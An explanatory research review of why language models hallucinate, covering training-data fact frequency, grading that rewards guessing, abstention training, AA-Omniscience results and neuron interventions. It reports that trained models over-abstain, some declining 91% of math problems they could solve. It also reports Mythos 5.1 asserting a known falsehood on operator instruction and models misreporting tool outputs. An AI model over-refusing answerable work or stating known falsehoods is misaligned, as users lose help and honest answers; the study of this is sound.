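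This method resembles Miao and Kearns' late upweighting, since both end by reinforcing facts already in the model's training data. But Dang and colleagues tested their model on people who were not in the added examples, and it improved even on types of fact that those examples left out. Narrowing cannot explain that improvement, because the test questions determined which people the model had to answer about.

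### Evidence from larger models and real training data

Few experiments connect the frequency of facts in real pretraining data with false answers. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) comes closer than the studies of synthetic biographies, because it counts how often short sequences of words from a prompt appear in a model's pretraining corpus. Prompts with more common sequences led to fewer false answers on average. But the words in a question can be common even when its answer is rare, so these counts don't measure the monofact rate. Easier questions may also happen to use more common words.

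A controlled experiment gives better evidence that frequency affects answers. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers continued training existing models on 4,000 sentences about 100 fictional people, arranged in pairs. They changed only how often each person appeared with a shared detail, restarting from the same model each time. When a person appeared with the detail relatively more often, the model was more likely to prefer that person as an answer, even though other details could point to someone else. Repetition can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them, by making a familiar but wrong answer more likely.

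Evidence from more advanced models is less clear. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 and other models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models hallucinated its code was −0.039, so frequency explained about 0.15% of the variation. But the researchers measured frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a concept that is common there may have a code that rarely appears in the models' training data.

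Dang and colleagues used the largest model in the fine-tuning experiments, repeating their main tests at 32 billion parameters and leaving models of 70 billion or more for future work. None of these studies measured the monofact rate of a frontier model's pretraining data and compared it with the falsehoods the model produced before post-training. Outside researchers would need access to both the data and the base model to do this. They could run a smaller version of the test on open models such as OLMo. They could choose one type of arbitrary fact, count how many examples in the corpus state a fact found nowhere else, and check how often the base model gets facts of that type wrong. They would still have to recognise the same fact in different wordings, which was easy with the synthetic biographies.

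## Can training teach a model to abstain when it does not know?

A model can avoid the falsehoods the theorems predict if it abstains whenever it lacks an answer. Developers can train models to do this, and in several experiments from 2025 and 2026 the training cut false answers by more than half. The trained models usually gave fewer right answers too, and the training often worked poorly on kinds of questions that its data did not include. Ordinary post-training tends to discourage abstaining, because most of the tests developers care about reward guessing.

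### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever c is above zero, even for a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday.

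In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know" (IDK). These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software repairs pass their tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, but under its rubric IDK may score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations. The researchers argue that adding special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

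The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model almost stopped abstaining. Across four sets of factual questions, its right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but false answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%.

### What post-training does to confidence

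Right-or-wrong rewards can also damage confidence calibration. Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and these are also the probabilities that each is right. It then answers correctly 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always giving the first answer would raise this to 60%, so reinforcement learning favours that. But a model that gives the same answer in every sample appears 100% confident in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

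The best-known evidence of such damage, OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, covered only multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) similarly compared base and post-trained versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.11 to 0.42 for the post-trained versions when questioned in the usual chat format. On average, post-training raised the error by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7 points, and the chat format raised the error by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1.

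Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points without any retraining.

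Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were often overconfident on open-ended questions too. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example dialogues, and a version trained further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The first two were better calibrated than the third. Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples both use log loss, but direct preference optimisation does not, which suggests that the loss of calibration depends on what post-training rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that benchmarks drive the choice of rewards, because developers optimise the accuracy that benchmarks measure and neglect calibration, which benchmarks generally don't measure.

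### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks adopt the scoring rule behind behavioural calibration, with the threshold t in each question's instructions and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability c of being right then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above the 0 for IDK only when c exceeds t. The table shows the effect on an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

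| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because a hidden penalty favours whichever model's tendency to abstain happens to suit it. If the threshold is stated, a single model can perform best at every threshold. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, not just specialised tests of hallucination.

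### Teaching refusals by example

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to show it examples of abstention. R-Tuning, a 2023 method, fine-tunes a model to express uncertainty about the questions it got wrong. Wei and colleagues tested a version that sampled 256 responses to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know".

Training Llama 3.1 8B to abstain cut its false answers from 53.1% to 33.5% of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. About 63% of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 62% before training, so it would have done about as well by abstaining at random. The same method worked more selectively on Qwen2.5 7B, whose error rate among answered questions fell from 73% to 54%, but that model then answered only 21% of the questions.

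R-Tuning requires the right answer to every training question. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried to do without them. They recorded the average log-probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, and treated a low value as a sign of doubt. They then fine-tuned the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest values and to repeat its original answers to the rest, whether or not those answers were right.

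Asaria and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 700 questions about people and things absent from the training questions. The largest Llama model's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but it answered only 38% of the 700. The smallest Qwen model answered only 8%. For all six models, they found no statistically detectable difference from training with labels when the share of questions answered was similar. When they instead gave the doubtful questions extra weight and trained the models to answer them, the error rate did not fall.

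They report about seven useful corrections for every right answer lost. If the original models answered every question, the error rates and coverage in their main results imply a lower ratio, between 1.6 and 4 depending on the model. For the largest Llama model the ratio is 1.6, about twice what random abstention would achieve.

Rare subjects caused many of the errors, as we would expect from the theorems on rare facts. The largest Llama model's error rate was 89% for the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% for the most popular. Fine-tuning reduced these errors by making the model abstain, and did not teach it the missing facts. The method also cannot detect wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability, and it trains the model to repeat them.

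### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without deciding in advance which questions a model should decline. Wei and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to one question. Suppose it writes eight, of which six are wrong and two are IDK.
2. A second language model compares them with the reference answer. A right answer earns +1, IDK earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.
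3. The training program subtracts the average reward, here −0.75, from each reward. This leaves +0.75 for IDK and −0.25 for a wrong answer. It then divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, to get +1.73 and −0.58.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

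With a right-or-wrong reward, all eight responses would earn −1, so the model would learn nothing from the group. With Wei and colleagues' reward, IDK becomes more likely on this question. If five responses had been right, one wrong and two IDK, the average would have been +0.5, and IDK would have become less likely. IDK scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the reward favors abstaining when less than 50% of the model's attempted answers are right.

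Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on four. Its false answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. But reinforcement learning can also improve a model's answers, and the version trained with a right-or-wrong reward got 36.7% right, so learning to abstain may have lowered the share of right answers by nearly six points. They also found that the model gave far fewer false answers with high confidence, although its confidence rose overall.

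In a version of the experiment that gave the model retrieved documents to read, raising the reward for IDK from −0.5 to +0.5 increased abstentions from 15.4% to 33.7% and reduced false answers from 26.9% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell from 57.7% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that adjusting this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

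Developers can adjust the penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a wrong answer a reward of −λ, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ). It suggests λ = 1 for homework help (a threshold of 50%) and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis (about 99%). However, a model trained with one fixed penalty learns only one level of caution.

### One model for every threshold

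Wu and colleagues tried to train a model with a different threshold in each prompt, but the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to the division by the standard deviation in step 3.

Suppose half the responses in a group are IDK and half are wrong. At t = 0.5 the rewards are 0 and −1, and at t = 0.9 they are 0 and −9. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives +1 for IDK and −1 for a wrong answer in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It can still matter in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and IDKs together, but He and colleagues found that such groups were uncommon and became rarer during training.

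He and colleagues removed the division. Penalties at high thresholds then became so large that they could dominate training, so they multiplied all the rewards at a given threshold by (1 − t)ᵇ. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it hardly distinguished them. They therefore raised b gradually from 0 to 1.

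In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 4B on 30,000 questions, half mathematical and half factual, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the accuracy threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still well short of the 90% requested. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

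The model could correctly answer only about 5% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts. After the new training, its accuracy on this test still fell short of the requested threshold by an average of 38 points, compared with 39 for the ordinary model. The training made the model abstain more and halved its loss under a scoring rule that penalises errors, but refusing every question would have scored higher.

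### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach asks the model to state a confidence p with each answer and rewards it for getting p right. An ordinary program can then withhold any answer whose p is below the user's threshold. Wu and colleagues tried this after their first method failed. Their reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one.

If a model states confidence p in an answer that has probability c of being right, its expected reward is 2pc − p², which is highest when p = c. At c = 0.7, for example, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40. Wu and colleagues derived the formula by averaging the rewards for answering and abstaining over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the model does not need to be given the user's threshold in advance.

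In one study, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. On 100 very hard problems, its calibration error was 0.177 and its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 0.560 and 36.1% for a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore need not harm confidence calibration, even though it does not train a model to match the distribution of real text.

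Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA without any training on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, while accuracy fell from 6.2% to 5.8%. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. But with so few right answers, a calibration error of 0.459 means the model was still far too confident. Wu and colleagues also took confidence scores from the part of the training system that predicts rewards. These scores had a calibration error of only 0.061 on the hard mathematics problems but 0.665 on SimpleQA, so good calibration on one subject did not guarantee it on another.

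Stated confidence can also be coarse. He et al. found that a model trained with a similar reward stated its confidence only in multiples of 10%, so changing the threshold from 71% to 79% would not change which answers it gave.

### Leaving the answering model unchanged

Training a separate program to decide which answers to show may be easier than changing the model that writes them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3 14B and thresholds of 65% and 85%.

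Terven and colleagues' twelve reinforcement learning runs gave inconsistent results. Repeating the same training with different random seeds sometimes reversed the difference between two methods, and raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only about two points. Throughout training, they used the reward scaling that corresponds to b = 1, which He and colleagues found made thresholds hard to distinguish. This may explain why coverage changed so little, although the two studies also differed in their models, data and amount of training.

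Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the model to judge whether a proposed answer was right, using 8,000 answers to questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. This separate selector did better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence, which they had calibrated on other questions. With the selector, the model answered 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% with the filter. The selector also produced better probability estimates. The true error rates are probably lower, because the automatic grader accepted only listed answers. A human review of 150 responses found 40 that the grader had wrongly marked as errors.

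On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, the selector answered only 9.5%, and 43.0% of its answers were wrong. It still scored better than the filter, but worse than a system that always abstained.

Prompts can change when a model abstains, without training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under these rules, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence exceeds 70%. The prompt also listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether it would have been right.

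On PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and its error rate on those answers fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. It kept 81% of the answers it would have got right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B also made fewer errors, but all three models still had error rates above the 30% maximum that a 70% threshold should guarantee. For GPT-5 mini, keeping the same number of answers by choosing those with the highest stated confidence gave a slightly lower error rate (32.3%), although its stated confidence was better calibrated with the I-CALM prompt.

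The models did not use the points to calculate when to answer. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have raised GPT-5 mini's threshold for answering to above 99%, but its error rate among answered questions barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. The reward for IDK had a much larger effect. Zong and colleagues then tried the method on five models and three sets of questions, and the full prompt targeted errors better than partial versions in 14 of the 15 combinations.

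### Over-abstention and new subjects

The table puts these results on a common scale, with the first three columns of results given as percentages of all questions. The percentages for Asaria and colleagues' model were calculated on the assumption that it answered every question before training. The selector's starting point is the original model with the threshold in its prompt. Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because they share a model and test sets, while the other rows use different questions.

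| Method and model | Right | False | Abstained | Error among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples, Llama 3.1 8B (Wei and colleagues) | 32.1 → 19.9 | 53.1 → 33.5 | 14.8 → 46.6 | 62.3 → 62.7 |
| Penalty for errors, Llama 3.1 8B (Wei and colleagues) | 32.1 → 31.0 | 53.1 → 20.5 | 14.8 → 48.5 | 62.3 → 39.8 |
| Model's own doubt, Llama 3.1 8B (Asaria and colleagues) | 55.5 → 31.8 | 44.5 → 6.2 | 0 → 62.0 | 44.5 → 16.4 |
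| Separate selector, Qwen3 14B (Terven and colleagues) | 45.3 → 26.4 | 34.1 → 4.5 | 20.6 → 69.1 | 42.9 → 14.5 |
| Prompt only, GPT-5 mini (Zong and colleagues) | 45.3 → 36.4 | 51.7 → 20.0 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 53.3 → 35.5 |

Every method caused some over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it would probably have got right. Wu and colleagues propose a test for this. If a user sets a threshold of 75%, the model should decline only sets of questions of which it would have got fewer than 75% right. In an extreme case, Zong and colleagues simply told Llama 3 8B to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, and it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

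Models can also over-abstain by chance. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies models that consult retrieved documents, examined questions to which a model sometimes replied IDK and sometimes gave an answer. For many of these questions, the answers were mostly wrong, so abstaining made sense. For some, more than half the answers were right, and for a few, nearly all were. A fixed reward for IDK is the same in all these cases, so *CalibraRL* proposes varying the reward with how well the model does on each question.

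A change of subject can make over-abstention much worse. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on factual questions, then tested them on school mathematics problems. Before this training, the Llama model solved 83.0% of the problems. After training on refusal examples, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The model trained with a penalty for errors abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

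## How do current models trade correct answers against false ones?

The best models of late 2026 answer many more hard factual questions correctly than the best models of a year earlier, and they make fewer false statements. But two models that get the same share of questions right can differ greatly in how often they are wrong, because one guesses where the other abstains. The difference is clearest in tests that don't allow web search and that count abstentions separately from errors.

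### How the tests work

OpenAI's SimpleQA test grades responses as right, wrong or not attempted. Other developers have used a revised version, SimpleQA Verified, alongside their own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions. Of the model's responses, 60.1% were right and 12.9% were uncertain, which leaves 27.0% wrong.

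*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the final set difficult, so the scores don't indicate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

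The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades the response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and the question as not attempted if the model replies that it isn't certain.

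The main score is

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A model therefore loses 1 point for a wrong answer, the penalty that corresponds to a threshold of 50%. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested when the benchmark came out in November 2025.

### A hallucination rate that ignores right answers

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but its denominator is neither all questions nor the questions answered. It is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

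hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The falsehood rate is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. GPT-5, for instance, answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave false answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

The table applies the same arithmetic to nine models. The figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.1 Opus, Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from Jackson and colleagues, and the rest come from later Artificial Analysis leaderboards. Labels such as "high" and "max" indicate how much a model was set to reason before answering. Most of the shares of wrong answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point, and the rates in the last two columns may be off by a few points.

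| Model | Right | Wrong (falsehood rate) | Partly right or abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 42% |
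| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), newer question set | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

When Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 answered a question, they were wrong about equally often, 58% and 56% of the time. Haiku's hallucination rate was still far lower, at 26% against 81%. It made fewer false statements because it answered far fewer questions. Jackson and colleagues call Haiku more reliable than other models of similar accuracy, which is fair if reliability means declining questions it can't answer correctly, but most of the answers it did give were wrong.

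On a 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows very little and declines to answer nearly every question. In contrast, *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only fifteenth for avoiding hallucination.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all from among those it now abstains on, it would make the same number of false statements, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). This can affect rankings, because Artificial Analysis includes the rate in its overall index of model quality. According to Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination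 rate) makes up 5%. If the index uses both percentages without rescaling them, the extra correct answers would add 0.10 points and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14, so learning more facts would slightly lower the model's score.

### Similar accuracy, half the falsehoods

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got nearly the same share of questions right, but the newer model gave fewer false answers. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard that included both, their accuracies were 56% and 55%, and their net scores (percentage correct minus percentage false) were 16 and 33. Gemini 3 Pro therefore answered about 40% of the questions falsely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 22%.

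The two models each failed to answer about 45% of the questions correctly, which missing knowledge can explain. But one gave a false answer in 91% of those cases and the other in 49%, so their falsehood rates over all questions differ by 18 points. That difference has to come from how the models behave when they lack the answer.

Answering fewer questions would not by itself have produced this result. If Gemini 3 Pro had abstained at random until it answered as few questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would have got about 45% of all questions right and 32% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on both measures, so either it is fairly good at withholding doubtful answers or it can supply some facts that Gemini 3 Pro could not. The scores can't separate these explanations because they don't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro would have answered the questions it declined.

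The 22% that remained false are harder to classify. Gemini 3.1 Pro could in principle have abstained on all of them, and it was instructed to do so unless it was confident. The false answers may have been confident mistakes or low-confidence guesses. A stricter policy would remove the guesses while losing few correct answers, but removing the confident mistakes would also remove many correct answers given with the same confidence.

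### More knowledge or more abstention?

OpenAI's models have reduced falsehoods at different times by answering more questions correctly and by abstaining more often. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, right answers rose from 39% to 57% and false ones fell from 49% to 37%, while partial answers and abstentions fell from 12% to 6%. GPT-5.5 made fewer false statements only because it got more questions right. Among the questions it did not get right, it gave false answers slightly more often than GPT-5 did.

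The next improvement, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, came mainly from fewer false answers. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44, up from 20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate models, the lowest of which got 65%, so it answered at most about 65% of questions correctly and at most about 21% falsely. False answers therefore fell by at least 16 percentage points, while correct answers rose by at most 8. Partial answers and abstentions rose from about 6% of questions to at least 14%.

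Anthropic's most recent improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly and about 24% incorrectly, while Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and about 12% incorrectly. Partial answers and abstentions made up about 9% for both. The comparison probably understates the improvement, because the questions became harder between the two tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

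Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to approved organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public AA-Omniscience questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. If the two models knew the same facts, about half of the extra answers must have been right. That is a reasonable trade for a user who will accept an answer with an even chance of being right, but a bad one for a user who needs to be 75% sure.

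Google seems to have gone furthest in the other direction. Two of its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the new question set, at 4%, so they must answer fewer than about 4% of all questions falsely. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 22% falsely on the older set. Neither Gemini 4 model is among the top three for net score, the lowest of which is 64, so neither gets more than about 66% right. At least 30% of their responses must then be partial answers or abstentions, up from 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini 4 models may differ from Gemini 3.1 Pro in size as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but extra knowledge alone could not have produced these numbers.

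### The best model depends on the cost of an error

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark because the scoring deducts only as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. A doctor or lawyer might want a much larger penalty. At a confidence threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than abstaining from every question.

Suppose a Gemini 4 model gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gets 2% of all questions wrong. It would score 48 with the benchmark's penalty, well behind Fable 5.2's 67. With the penalty of 9, it would score 32 and be ahead of Fable 5.2. The two models would tie at a threshold of about 74%.

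This calculation is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, because the benchmark's prompt calls for confidence without specifying how much. A model told to answer only when 90% sure might have abstained more, as the models Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 did.

Safeguards also complicate the scores, because a blocked question can look like an abstention even though it reveals nothing about what the model knows. Anthropic's filters block some questions about biology and cybersecurity, and "default fallback" in Artificial Analysis' listings means that another model answers in Claude Fable 5's place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored 93.18% on the science test GPQA Diamond when Claude Opus 4.8 retried the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

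Differences in testing may also explain why Anthropic reports a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 (0.57 on its scale), while Artificial Analysis reports 43 for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. Anthropic used only the public questions and sorted answers into three grades instead of four. The choice of questions is probably not the main reason. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions, although it made that comparison on the newer set. Scores from a system card and a leaderboard should not be ranked together.

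### What looking things up can change

All these results come from models working without web search. In everyday use, a model can often look up facts, including those too recent to be in its training data, so it has to answer fewer questions without knowing the facts. It still needs a way to decide what to do when the search fails.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions. It is confident and right on 600, confident but wrong on 150, and unsure about 250. Without search, if it guesses whenever it is unsure and every guess is wrong, it makes 400 false statements. Now suppose it searches when it is unsure and finds the answer four times out of five, which leaves 50 questions unresolved. If it guesses wrong on all 50, it makes 200 false statements, and if it abstains, it makes 150. Search doesn't remove those 150 confident mistakes because the model searches only when it is unsure.

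If the model searched on every question and again succeeded four times out of five, it would still lack only 80 of the 400 answers it didn't know. It would make 80 false statements if it guessed on those and none if it abstained. But it would also spend time and money looking up 600 answers it already knew.

Jackson and colleagues argue that good calibration leads to efficient tool use, because a poorly calibrated model searches when it doesn't need to and fails to search when it should. They suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has little knowledge but often abstains, may work well in a system that passes hard questions to external tools. They also point out that searching takes knowledge, since a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing and base its answer on an irrelevant page.

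Experiments support the view that giving a model retrieved documents doesn't remove the choice between guessing and abstaining. When Wei and colleagues gave documents to a small Llama model, its falsehood rate depended on how strongly its training had rewarded "I don't know". The model had documents in every case, so the difference came from how readily it answered.

Search can also cause closed-domain errors, because the model may misreport what it finds. Anthropic checks for this "input hallucination", which covers misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages, in an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than its predecessors, but did not find that it had stopped.

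### Why these scores can't test the theorems

Outsiders can't compare a falsehood rate such as GPT-5.5's 37% with the minimum that the theorems on rare facts predict, because that minimum depends on the monofact rate, and developers don't disclose their training data in enough detail to calculate it. Anthropic says only that the data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and that it removes duplicates. Removing duplicates can raise the monofact rate by turning a repeated fact into a monofact, while model-written text can lower it by repeating a fact that people recorded only once.

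Even a known monofact rate for the whole corpus would not give a minimum falsehood rate for this benchmark. The theorems assume questions drawn in the same proportions as the training data, while AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen because models found them hard. Many of the facts come from official documents and standard reference works, which other texts may quote many times. The theorems also concern models that keep their generative calibration, and every model in the table has been post-trained, which can remove it. A model's falsehood rate on this benchmark therefore neither confirms the theorems nor counts as evidence against them.

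The benchmark records only answers, so it can't measure generative calibration, which is hard to measure even with full access to a model. It doesn't measure confidence calibration either, because the answers don't include confidence estimates. A model with accurate confidence could get the same score as a badly overconfident one that happens to abstain on the right subjects.

Models make some false statements that neither more knowledge nor a better sense of their own uncertainty would prevent. Anthropic also ran MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or an operator's instructions. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than most recent Claude models. Following an operator's instructions, it wrote that the moon landing was faked, although it had already identified the claim as false and the request as "low-harm" in its reasoning.

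## Can hallucination be traced to particular neurons and switched off?

Some researchers look for the parts of a trained model that are most active when it states a falsehood and change only those parts, whereas abstention training adjusts the whole model. They have found small groups of neurons whose activity helps predict whether an answer is false, but there is little evidence that suppressing these neurons makes a model more truthful. Other internal signals have a stronger effect on whether a model answers or abstains, but changing them can also make it decline questions it could have answered.

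### How researchers find the neurons

Most language models process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward network. Its activation is a number that sets how strongly it adds its own fixed pattern to the layer's output.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for neurons associated with hallucination. Their method has four steps:

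1. They ask a model each trivia question ten times. They keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly without abstaining.
2. GPT-4o marks the words in each response that state the answer. For every neuron, the researchers then measure the size of its output at those words as a fraction of the layer's total output. They do the same for the remaining words.
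3. They fit a classifier that estimates from a weighted sum of these fractions whether the words state a false answer. A penalty on the weights drives most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons".
4. They multiply the activations of these neurons by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model runs. Setting α = 0 switches the neurons off, and α = 3 triples their effect.

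The third step minimises

prediction loss + λ × Σ |weight|

where a larger λ leaves fewer neurons in the classifier. In every model, the selected neurons made up less than 0.1% of the total. The table compares their accuracy at detecting false answers with that of the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each test of trivia, web or biomedical questions had equal numbers of true and false answers, so a coin toss would score 50%.

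| Model | Neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web questions) | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
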